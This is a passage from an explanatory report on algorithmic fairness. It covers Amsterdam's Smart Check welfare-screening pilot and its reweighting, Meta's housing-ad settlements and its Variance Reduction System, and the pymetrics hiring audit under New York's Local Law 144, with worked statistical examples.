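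Lighthouse overstated the trade-off when it wrote that, if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share of people flagged, or in both. Under the theorems, certain gaps cannot all be zero, but narrowing one need not widen another. Suppose the base rates are still 60% and 47%, but a better model catches 80% of the real cases in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The gap in false positive rates falls from 18 percentage points to zero, the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 points to 4.7, and the gap in the share flagged from 18.5 points to 9.1.

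Amsterdam didn't have such a model, and when it adjusted the one it had, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Such trade-offs are common when accuracy stays about the same. Better evidence about applicants can improve several measures together, which matters to anyone deciding what to do next. It also matters how much inequality a city will tolerate. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that, with a small margin of error, many models can roughly satisfy three fairness measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" leaves some room, and how much depends on the data.

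### Reweighting the training data

The city first ran the model on real applications in May 2022. Experts then examined the applications it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, so they tried debiasing, which means changing the data, the model or its output to make a chosen measure more equal between groups.

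The technique it used, reweighting, changes how much each case counts in training but leaves the labels as they are. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and label expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number actually in the data.

Suppose the data contain 300 people with a non-Western nationality, 180 of them labelled suspicious, and 700 with a Western nationality, 329 of them labelled suspicious. Overall, 50.9% carry the label. If the label were equally common in both groups, about 153 of the non-Western group would have it, so each of the 180 gets a weight of 153 / 180, or 0.85. The 120 non-Western people without the label get a weight of 1.23. In the Western group, the weights are 1.08 for suspicious cases and 0.93 for the rest. After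 weighting, suspicion is equally common in both groups, and the model is less likely to raise someone's score for a feature that mainly distinguishes migrants from other applicants. Amsterdam's reweighting raised and lowered the weights of the same groups.

In testing, the debiasing made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's own tests. The city wrote in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

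The city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse's later tests found that men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already been at a disadvantage compared with other applicants, and that gap grew after the reweighting. These tests were limited because the city could not recreate the original split into training and test data when it reran its analysis. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the pattern was the same.

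Ionescu and colleagues show how reweighting can move errors from one group to another. They simulated thousands of datasets in which they knew every label was correct. In one set-up, a minority making up a fifth of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, roughly 82 more per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Their main concern is medicine, where a missed case may mean an untreated patient. In welfare enforcement the more obvious harm is a false flag, so reweighting benefits the group with the higher base rate, and others may be wrongly flagged more often. The simulations can't show whether this happened in Amsterdam, where the labels were in doubt. If caseworkers' prejudice had inflated the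 number of migrants labelled suspicious, reweighting would have corrected part of that error.

### The pilot of 2023

The city used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse (the register lists the pilot as April to July), and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

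The excess of investigations arose because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious, so its scores suited a population with the same share. Staff flagged 7% of real applicants, which is a rough guide to the true share. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Correcting for the lower base rate multiplies those odds by 7/93, which leaves a probability of about 9%. To select people who really had a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that suspicious applications look alike in both populations, but it shows how far off a threshold can be when the base rate changes. The remedy was to raise the threshold, which Lighthouse thought the city could easily have done.

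The bias was harder to explain and fix. Raising the threshold shortens the list of people to investigate but doesn't change how the model ranks them, so there is no reason to expect more equal treatment of men and women. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates. But Smart Check would then have needed to look up each applicant's sex and nationality and hold some people to a stricter standard, which is uncomfortably close to what the tax authorities had done. A second round of reweighting might have reduced the bias or moved the errors again.

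Part of the reversal may also have been chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Two equally treated groups of that size would differ by at least this much about one time in six. Chance would be a weaker explanation if the error rate were higher. The applicants may also have changed since the training data were collected. City staff decided which flags were mistaken, so their judgement could have affected the result too. Nobody has established which of these factors mattered most.

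Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center version of the investigation instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. De Koning said afterwards that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

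### Whether to score applicants at all

The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare, had objections that more testing would not have resolved. City employees presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Over two further meetings, council members persuaded the employees to use fewer variables and to drop age, then stopped taking part. In March 2022, two months before the test that exposed the bias against migrants, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

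This objection doesn't depend on any of the four measures. A model with identical error rates for every group would still assign a suspicion score to everyone who asked for help. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. He may have been right that they would never have agreed, but they had given a reason, and the city responded by improving the model. A page on Open Research Amsterdam, a municipal website, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That is true of the variables, but it presents the council's request to stop as a contribution to the design.

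Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, warned that equalising results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off. Fixing that could then leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off, and so on through ever smaller groups in which bias is harder to detect. More basically, he questioned whether a government may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

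Scoring people to help them avoids some of this objection, though perhaps not all of it. Since 2022 the national benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may need help to avoid large childcare benefit repayments, and by June 2024 more than 1,800 had accepted help. But the national audit office found that staff looking for abuse could read the notes of staff offering help, and the benefits office was still using the algorithm in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

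Amsterdam's officials had a serious reply to their critics, because while testing Smart Check they had also measured the mistakes of their own caseworkers. Few organisations do this before automating a task. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so rejecting the model meant keeping another biased way of selecting applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, later said that many of de Zwart's concerns applied to the caseworkers too, and Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was unimpressed by this argument. Her group had always said that the existing process discriminated.

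The reply works against anyone who rejected Smart Check only because it was biased. It is weaker against the Participation Council, which could consistently object to suspicion in both forms. Still, a city that investigates only some applicants has to choose them somehow. Checking everyone treats applicants equally, but when Amsterdam visited every applicant's home, as it did until 2007, that was not much gentler. Some council members would have preferred to spend the money on staff who would contact residents personally. That would not have settled how to choose whom to investigate, but it might have prevented some of the mistakes that investigators were looking for.

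### How the city came to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the elected city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He said a few months later that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing, because the pilot had shown the algorithm to be heavily biased, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me".

He could be held to that standard because the city had said in advance what success would look like. In its public register entry, it promised fairer treatment, better selection and fewer unnecessary investigations, and said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Within months, the pilot's results on a limited number of applications contradicted those promises. Officials who had only promised a "responsible" system would have had more room to argue. Stopping was also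 fairly cheap. The city put its costs at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and unlike the Australian government, it had not budgeted for large savings from the system.

The city council had little part in the design, and its power to question the alderman mattered more. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, when the city had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Political pressure was growing when officials ended the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The Participation Council had made its case much earlier but could only advise. In January 2024 the city council abolished it, citing an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision, published in the municipality's official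 gazette, does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) gives clients or representatives of their organisations at least six of up to twelve seats on a successor body.

Bodaar said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI again to assess welfare applicants, but the city did not give up algorithms in general. Its executive had told the municipal audit office in October 2023 that doing so was neither possible nor desirable, according to a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam (2023).

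Caseworkers, whose biases the city had measured, resumed the screening. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. In a mid-2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that bias could not be prevented entirely because everyone has it. A second person already checked every decision on an application. He also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks include people whom staff would not have chosen to investigate, so they can show whether staff overlook errors more often in some groups than in others. The investigations used to train Smart Check could not show this.

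## Meta: two technical changes to settle claims of discriminatory advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has twice changed its advertising software to settle claims of discrimination in housing ads. In 2019 it agreed with fair housing groups to modify a tool that finds new audiences for advertisers, but researchers found that the modified tool produced almost the same racial skew as the original. In 2022 it agreed with the US Justice Department to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts an ad's bids so that the people who see the ad better match the people who could have seen it. VRS met its targets, but an outside evaluation in 2025 found that when VRS was on, ads reached fewer people for the same money.

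Meta had to agree on its measure of fairness with the government, and a federal court could enforce the result, whereas Amsterdam chose its own measure and could end its project whenever it liked.

### How an auction can skew the audience for a housing ad

A landlord can ask Facebook to show an ad for a flat to every adult in a city, but a small budget will reach only some of them, and Meta's software picks which. Each time there is room for an ad on someone's screen, the software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the ads compete on their total value:

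total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget and let it set the bids.

Suppose the landlord bids $2 a click, and ignore the quality score. If the software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, showing the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. Against rival ads worth 5 cents, it wins every auction for men and none for women. Real predictions and rivals vary from person to person, so the skew is seldom this complete. Competition can also cause a skew even when the predictions are the same. If men and women were equally likely to click but clothing shops paid more to reach women, the landlord's ad would still go mostly to men.

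Targeting ads does little harm for most products, since an ad for golf clubs is wasted on people who don't play golf. But the Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin, and a person who never sees an ad for a flat may lose a chance at it. The software also learns from what similar people clicked on before, so it can repeat old patterns of segregation.

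In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured the skew by buying ads for houses and rental flats in North Carolina with identical targeting. Some ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, similar to that of a generic ad they ran for comparison, while others reached one that was only 51% Black. The targeting could not explain this difference, but the researchers could not tell which features of the ads caused it, or how large the skew was for housing ads in general.

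### Special Ad Audiences

The first settlement mainly concerned the choices Meta offered advertisers. In March 2019 the company settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), in December 2019 Meta stopped letting housing advertisers select audiences by categories that described protected traits or were closely related to them. It also put active housing ads in a public library, where people could search for ads Meta had not shown them.

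Meta also had to modify a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives the tool a source list, such as its current customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. A landlord with mostly white tenants would probably get a mostly white audience. The modified version, Special Ad Audiences, also found similar users but did not use certain demographic information as input.

Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested both tools with source lists whose racial make-up they knew. From a list of Black people, Lookalike Audiences built an audience that contained 61% of a large test group of Black people but only 16% of a similar white group. Special Ad Audiences showed a similar, slightly smaller skew. The researchers called their results suggestive rather than conclusive because they could examine only the audience members who lived in North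 Carolina, and most members probably lived elsewhere.

The likely reason is that where people live and what they click on are correlated with race, so a tool that has to find people who resemble a mostly Black list will tend to find Black people, even without a field for race. The same thing likely happened in Amsterdam, where a model that left out nationality still wrongly flagged migrants more often.

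Meta withdrew Special Ad Audiences after about three years. The 2022 settlement required this for housing ads, and *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022) announced that Meta would also withdraw them for employment and credit ads. The withdrawal ended a problem that the modification had barely reduced, but the skew that arose in the auction remained.

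### The settlement of 2022

The Department of Housing and Urban Development had complained about both ad targeting and ad delivery in August 2018, and it charged Meta with discrimination in March 2019. The Justice Department took over the case and filed a lawsuit and a settlement together on 21 June 2022. It alleged that Meta discriminated intentionally by classifying users according to protected traits and designing algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, meaning that the algorithms affected groups differently regardless of Meta's intent. Meta denied both claims.

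Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was trivial for the company but the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The settlement provided no compensation for users. Once VRS was running, the government gave up its own claims over the alleged discrimination, including any for damages or restitution.

It would have been hard to compensate individuals. Someone who never saw an ad for a flat probably doesn't know that anything happened, and has no document like a Robodebt notice, which listed a sum of money. Even Meta could only have guessed which users would have seen the ad under a fairer system, and which of them would have rented the flat. A change to the software is therefore a more natural remedy for Meta's case than it was for Robodebt.

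The settlement gave Meta and the government until December 2022 to agree on how much VRS would have to reduce the skew. If they failed, the settlement would become void and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. They agreed on targets in January 2023, which extended the settlement to four years.

### How VRS changes an ad's audience

VRS first calculates a benchmark for each ad. It takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and counts all the ads they saw. A group's eligible ratio is its share of that total. If men saw 60% of the ads, their eligible ratio is 0.6, even if they make up only half of the users.

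While the ad runs, VRS measures each group's delivery ratio, which is its share of the ad's impressions (the times the ad appears on a screen). It then computes what the settlement calls variance, which is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women receive 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would make delivery match the benchmark. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, as an excess in one group and a shortfall in the other.

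Meta takes users' gender from their profiles. It estimates race from surnames and census data about where people live, and sorts the estimates into African American, Hispanic, white and other. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to the group totals.

Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains how VRS acts on these measurements. Before an auction, a machine-learning model takes the latest variance and a summary of the potential viewer as input, then adjusts a multiplier on the bid. Meta trained the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose adjustments that reduce variance. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.5 for women would raise the ad's value from 4 cents to 6, enough to beat a rival ad worth 5 cents. Multiplying it by 0.8 for men would lower the ad's value from 6 cents to 4.8, so it would lose to that rival.

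The model never receives an individual's gender or race. It can still shift an ad between groups, presumably because the summary of the viewer contains information correlated with those traits. Similar correlations are probably why leaving race out of the inputs did little to make the older tool, Special Ad Audiences, fair. VRS can correct a racial skew without that input because it measures the result and keeps adjusting.

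The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The targets rose during 2023. The final targets that the Justice Department announced for the 10% threshold were 91.7% of ads for sex and 81.0% for race. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with results from Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, in its first report and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

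| Share of housing ads with variance of | First target | First result, 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in the table, but a variance of 10% can be a large difference for a small group. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 0.2 and receive 0.1 of the impressions, with the difference going to white users, the variance is exactly 10%. The ad complies even though Black users' share of impressions is half their eligible ratio.

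Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recomputed the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. Its coverage figures matched Meta's to the decimal, as expected, since both applied the same formula to the same data. It also built an artificial dataset to test Meta's sampling, its added noise and its estimates of race. Coverage was sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, though Guidehouse considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. The settlement allowed Guidehouse to request any information it needed to verify that Meta had met the targets, with a court available to settle disputes, but did not require it to check whether the targets were good ones.

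### Testing VRS with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta, using tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta's rules require real housing ads to carry the label, so the researchers advertised other products: a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They tested each of the six ads for gender and for race on three separate audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

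Each audience list contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their location. In audits of this kind, researchers take the Black people on their list from some media markets and the white people from others, so that they can infer a viewer's race from their location. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for a day and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

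VRS greatly reduced the racial skew. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The gender skew was smaller to begin with, as variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the researchers could not see the eligible ratios. As a benchmark, they instead used the average delivery ratio of their VRS ads, 42% Black and 58% white, so the VRS ads were bound to be close to it on average. But the method did not force ads for golf and hair products to have such similar audiences, so that similarity is good evidence that VRS was working.

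In the same experiments, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. The second figure mostly follows from the first, since spreading a fixed $20 over 10% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. Advertisers pay the increase, and Meta doesn't tell them about it. If a landlord's budget is fixed, some people who would have seen the ad no longer do.

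Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had extended VRS to US employment and credit ads in October 2023. The settlement did not require the extension, and its targets did not apply to those ads. Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad in turn as housing, employment and credit. Its audience was 43–44% Black with the housing label and 55–60% Black with the other two, close to the 60–65% with no label. Variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels.

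This comparison tested only one ad on three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for treating the categories differently. Even so, it suggests that the enforceable targets mattered at least as much as the software. It also suggests that the audience change in the main experiment was not caused by the targeting restrictions that the housing label triggers alongside VRS. Employment and credit ads are subject to similar restrictions, and their audiences hardly changed.

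Other limits come from working without access to Meta's systems. The researchers inferred that the label switched VRS on. They showed the two versions of an ad to different people to keep the versions from bidding against each other, so the versions may have faced different rival advertisers. They measured only two racial groups, in one state. VRS also took a few hours to start working, so a one-day test may understate its effect on a longer campaign. These limits don't undermine the general result on race, but they are a reason not to treat 12.02% as the price American landlords pay.

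### Gaps in the targets

The targets are based on impressions, which include repeat views by the same person. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. VRS doesn't have to work this way, but a system that did would comply. The researchers recommend measuring reach instead, which is the number of different people who see an ad.

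Coverage also counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as an ad with a million. Since 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could in principle let the largest ads exceed it. To show how much this might matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. Housing ads may have a different spread of sizes, though the researchers cite data from Meta that suggest a similar pattern.

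There is no evidence that Meta left out the largest ads. Its own account gives a reason to expect smaller ads to fail more often, since VRS has fewer chances to correct an ad that few people see. In the 2024 results for race, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions stayed within 10%, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. This suggests that smaller ads did fail more often, but it does not show what happened to the very largest. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

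The targets also permit levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less rather than the other more. Suppose an ad receives 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the eligible audience is half men and half women. Cutting the men's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 10% to zero, but no additional women see the ad. VRS can raise bids for the under-served group, but the settlement doesn't prohibit a fall in total impressions.

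Something like levelling down happened with the hair product ad. In four of its six pairs, both groups under comparison saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost substantially and the other did not gain as much. These are small numbers from one product, and the researchers had to correct their figures for men after publication, but they show that the risk is more than theoretical.

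### Splitting the budget between groups

Fair ad delivery can cost less than it does under VRS. Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, and so cost less per person.

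The comparison shows that VRS is not the cheapest way to spread an ad more evenly, but the researchers do not present the alternative as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta's rules prevent housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender, so Meta would have to divide the money for them. Imana and colleagues think it could estimate race as it already does for VRS, but VRS uses race only in group totals. Separate campaigns would require Meta to assign each person to a racial group before deciding which ads to show them. Many users might object to that, even for a good purpose.

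In its 2023 account, Meta acknowledged that VRS must balance several goals at once, that measurements arrive with a delay, and that the choice of benchmark needs more discussion. Miranda Bogen, who had worked on the 2019 study of skewed delivery before joining Meta, wrote that account. Meta argued that it could not wait for everyone to agree on what fairness in advertising meant. This is a reasonable defence of building VRS, but a weaker defence of not telling advertisers how it affects prices.

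### When the legal remedy is a compliance metric

The legal process produced Meta's technical fix, whereas the Australian government improved a website while avoiding a ruling on legality. VRS therefore did not replace the law in the ordinary sense, and the court order made it enforceable, which a voluntary change would not have been. Meta had a deadline, fixed targets and a reviewer. If it missed the targets in two consecutive periods, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court.

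But agreeing on a metric narrowed the scope of the case. The complaint concerned all seven traits protected by the Fair Housing Act, while VRS measures only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that VRS does not protect people from discrimination based on disability, national origin, or a combination of traits. An ad could meet the targets for both sex and race and still miss most Black women if it reached enough Black men and white women. No court decided whether Meta had discriminated, and attention shifted from what the company owed the people affected to whether 81% of ads stayed within 10%.

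The settlement also covered only one kind of opportunity. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for for-profit and public colleges. Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. Some for-profit colleges have a record of predatory marketing, so the harm in education may come from seeing an ad rather than missing one. Matching the audience to a benchmark could help there too, but neither the settlement nor Meta's voluntary extension covered college ads.

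A trial might not have produced a better result. The government could have lost, and even if it had won, a judge would still have had to decide what Meta should change. VRS was running within about seven months of the settlement, while Idaho had still not fully replaced its Medicaid formula nine years after a court ordered it to. The parties could also have made the metric track the harm much more closely by counting people instead of impressions, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and requiring that total impressions not fall.

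They could also have limited the use of predictions in housing ads, which would have dealt with one cause of the skew instead of correcting its results. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off such predictions for housing, employment and credit ads. Competition between advertisers could still skew delivery, so this might work best alongside a system like VRS.

### After the settlement's term

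The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there is no public sign that the parties extended it. Meta does not appear to have said whether VRS is still running. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer guide updated a month before the oversight was due to end, still bars Lookalike Audiences and restricts targeting for housing ads, but it does not mention VRS.

The public record had become sparse well before then. The settlement called for a compliance report every four months, or about ten in total. The Justice Department's case page lists five, the last covering the period to August 2024. That page and the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* both date from January 2025, so later reviews may have taken place without appearing in either. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reports on its own announcement page, but it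 has not updated the page since.

If Meta has switched VRS off, advertisers and users may not notice, because the company never told them how it was adjusting the bids. Researchers could find out by running the paired $20 ads again.

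## Hiring tools: bias audits in New York and the lawsuit against Workday

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that screen job applicants with software to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares the software's results across demographic groups, but the law lets an employer keep using the software whatever the audit finds. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. In California, rejected applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. The court has let them argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but by December 2026 it had not decided whether the software discriminates.

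Meta had to meet numerical targets that a court could enforce. New York's law also relies on a number, the impact ratio, but sets no target for it.

### How pymetrics scored applicants and debiased its models

One of the best-documented screening tools came from pymetrics, a start-up acquired in 2022. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. An employer first had 50 to 100 of its best performers in a job play twelve short online games, which pymetrics had adapted from psychological research to measure mental traits such as appetite for risk. The software turned each person's play into numerical features, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees from a sample of earlier players. Applicants then played the same games, and the model scored them on how closely they resembled the employees. Those who scored in the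 bottom half were typically labelled "Not Recommended".

To debias a model, pymetrics left out race, sex and obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. Similar omissions had not prevented skewed results in Amsterdam or at Meta. Pymetrics also ran each model on a test group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, and compared pass rates by race and sex. Its staff searched through combinations of game features and chose the most accurate model whose pass rates were close enough.

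Such a search can succeed because models of similar accuracy may pass different people. For example, a model using reaction times might identify 75% of good performers and pass 30% of men and 21% of women. Without reaction times, it might identify 74% and pass 29% of men and 26% of women. The employer would lose little by choosing the second version. When pymetrics found no acceptable model, it could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or deploy nothing.

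Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to Northeastern University, and four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. To protect their independence, the auditors collected the money before delivering their findings, kept the right to publish unfavorable results, and did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned.

The auditors found that the code compared pass rates correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the software manipulated data about employees, as a dishonest client might, but could not get a biased model past the checks. The software would have let a data scientist upload a model without testing it. To guard against this, pymetrics used a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought these safeguards were reasonable.

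pymetrics passed the audit, but on a narrow question. The auditors had agreed in advance not to challenge its measure of fairness or to examine combinations of traits, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predicted performance at work, and they did not audit the yearly re-testing of models already in use. They also could not confirm that the test group resembled the people who would actually apply.

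### What the four-fifths rule measures

Pymetrics used the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. That is below the 0.80 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline American regulators set out in 1978.

A small employer could get a ratio of 0.70 by luck, so regulators also consider whether the gap is statistically significant. The usual test is

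*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two pass rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the pass rate of both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. With 100 men and 100 women, pass rates of 30% and 21% give a *z* of about 1.5, which is too low. With 1,000 of each, *z* is about 4.6.

Raising the women's pass rate to 24% would bring the ratio to 0.80, and the tool would satisfy the rule. It would still reject 760 of every 1,000 women, compared with 700 of every 1,000 men.

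Like the statistical parity measure in Amsterdam, the impact ratio depends only on who gets through, not on who could do the job. A lottery would score close to 1.00 for every group but would be useless for choosing employees. A hiring test also needs validity, meaning that people with higher scores perform better at work, and the impact ratio does not measure this.

The ratio also works poorly for disability. Applicants often don't disclose their disabilities, which vary so much that an average across disabled applicants could hide the fact that people with a tremor cannot play a particular game. pymetrics adapted its games for players with dyslexia or colour-blindness, which probably helped them more than a ratio would have.

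Even a perfect ratio doesn't help an applicant the software has misjudged. If a tool passes 30% of men and 30% of women, a capable woman it rejects has still lost her chance at the job, and the calculation doesn't prompt anyone to look at her application again.

### What New York requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The AI policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *NYC Local Law 144* (2021). An employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use without an audit counts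 as a separate violation.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so it covers groups that the pymetrics audit left out. It does not have to cover age or disability. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.50 can publish it and keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

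The department's rules also narrow which tools count. The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Under the rules, software does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each company judges for itself whether it meets this definition, so two companies could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters say they treat the score.

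*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can limit the audit to certain periods or regions if the summary discloses this.

### How pooled results hide differences between jobs

A vendor may combine data from many employers into a single audit, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of work. Combining the data can hide unequal treatment. For example, a vendor might screen for two jobs, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants.

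| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Second job | 40% | 58% | 0.69 |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one against women and the other against men, but the combined audit shows perfect equality.

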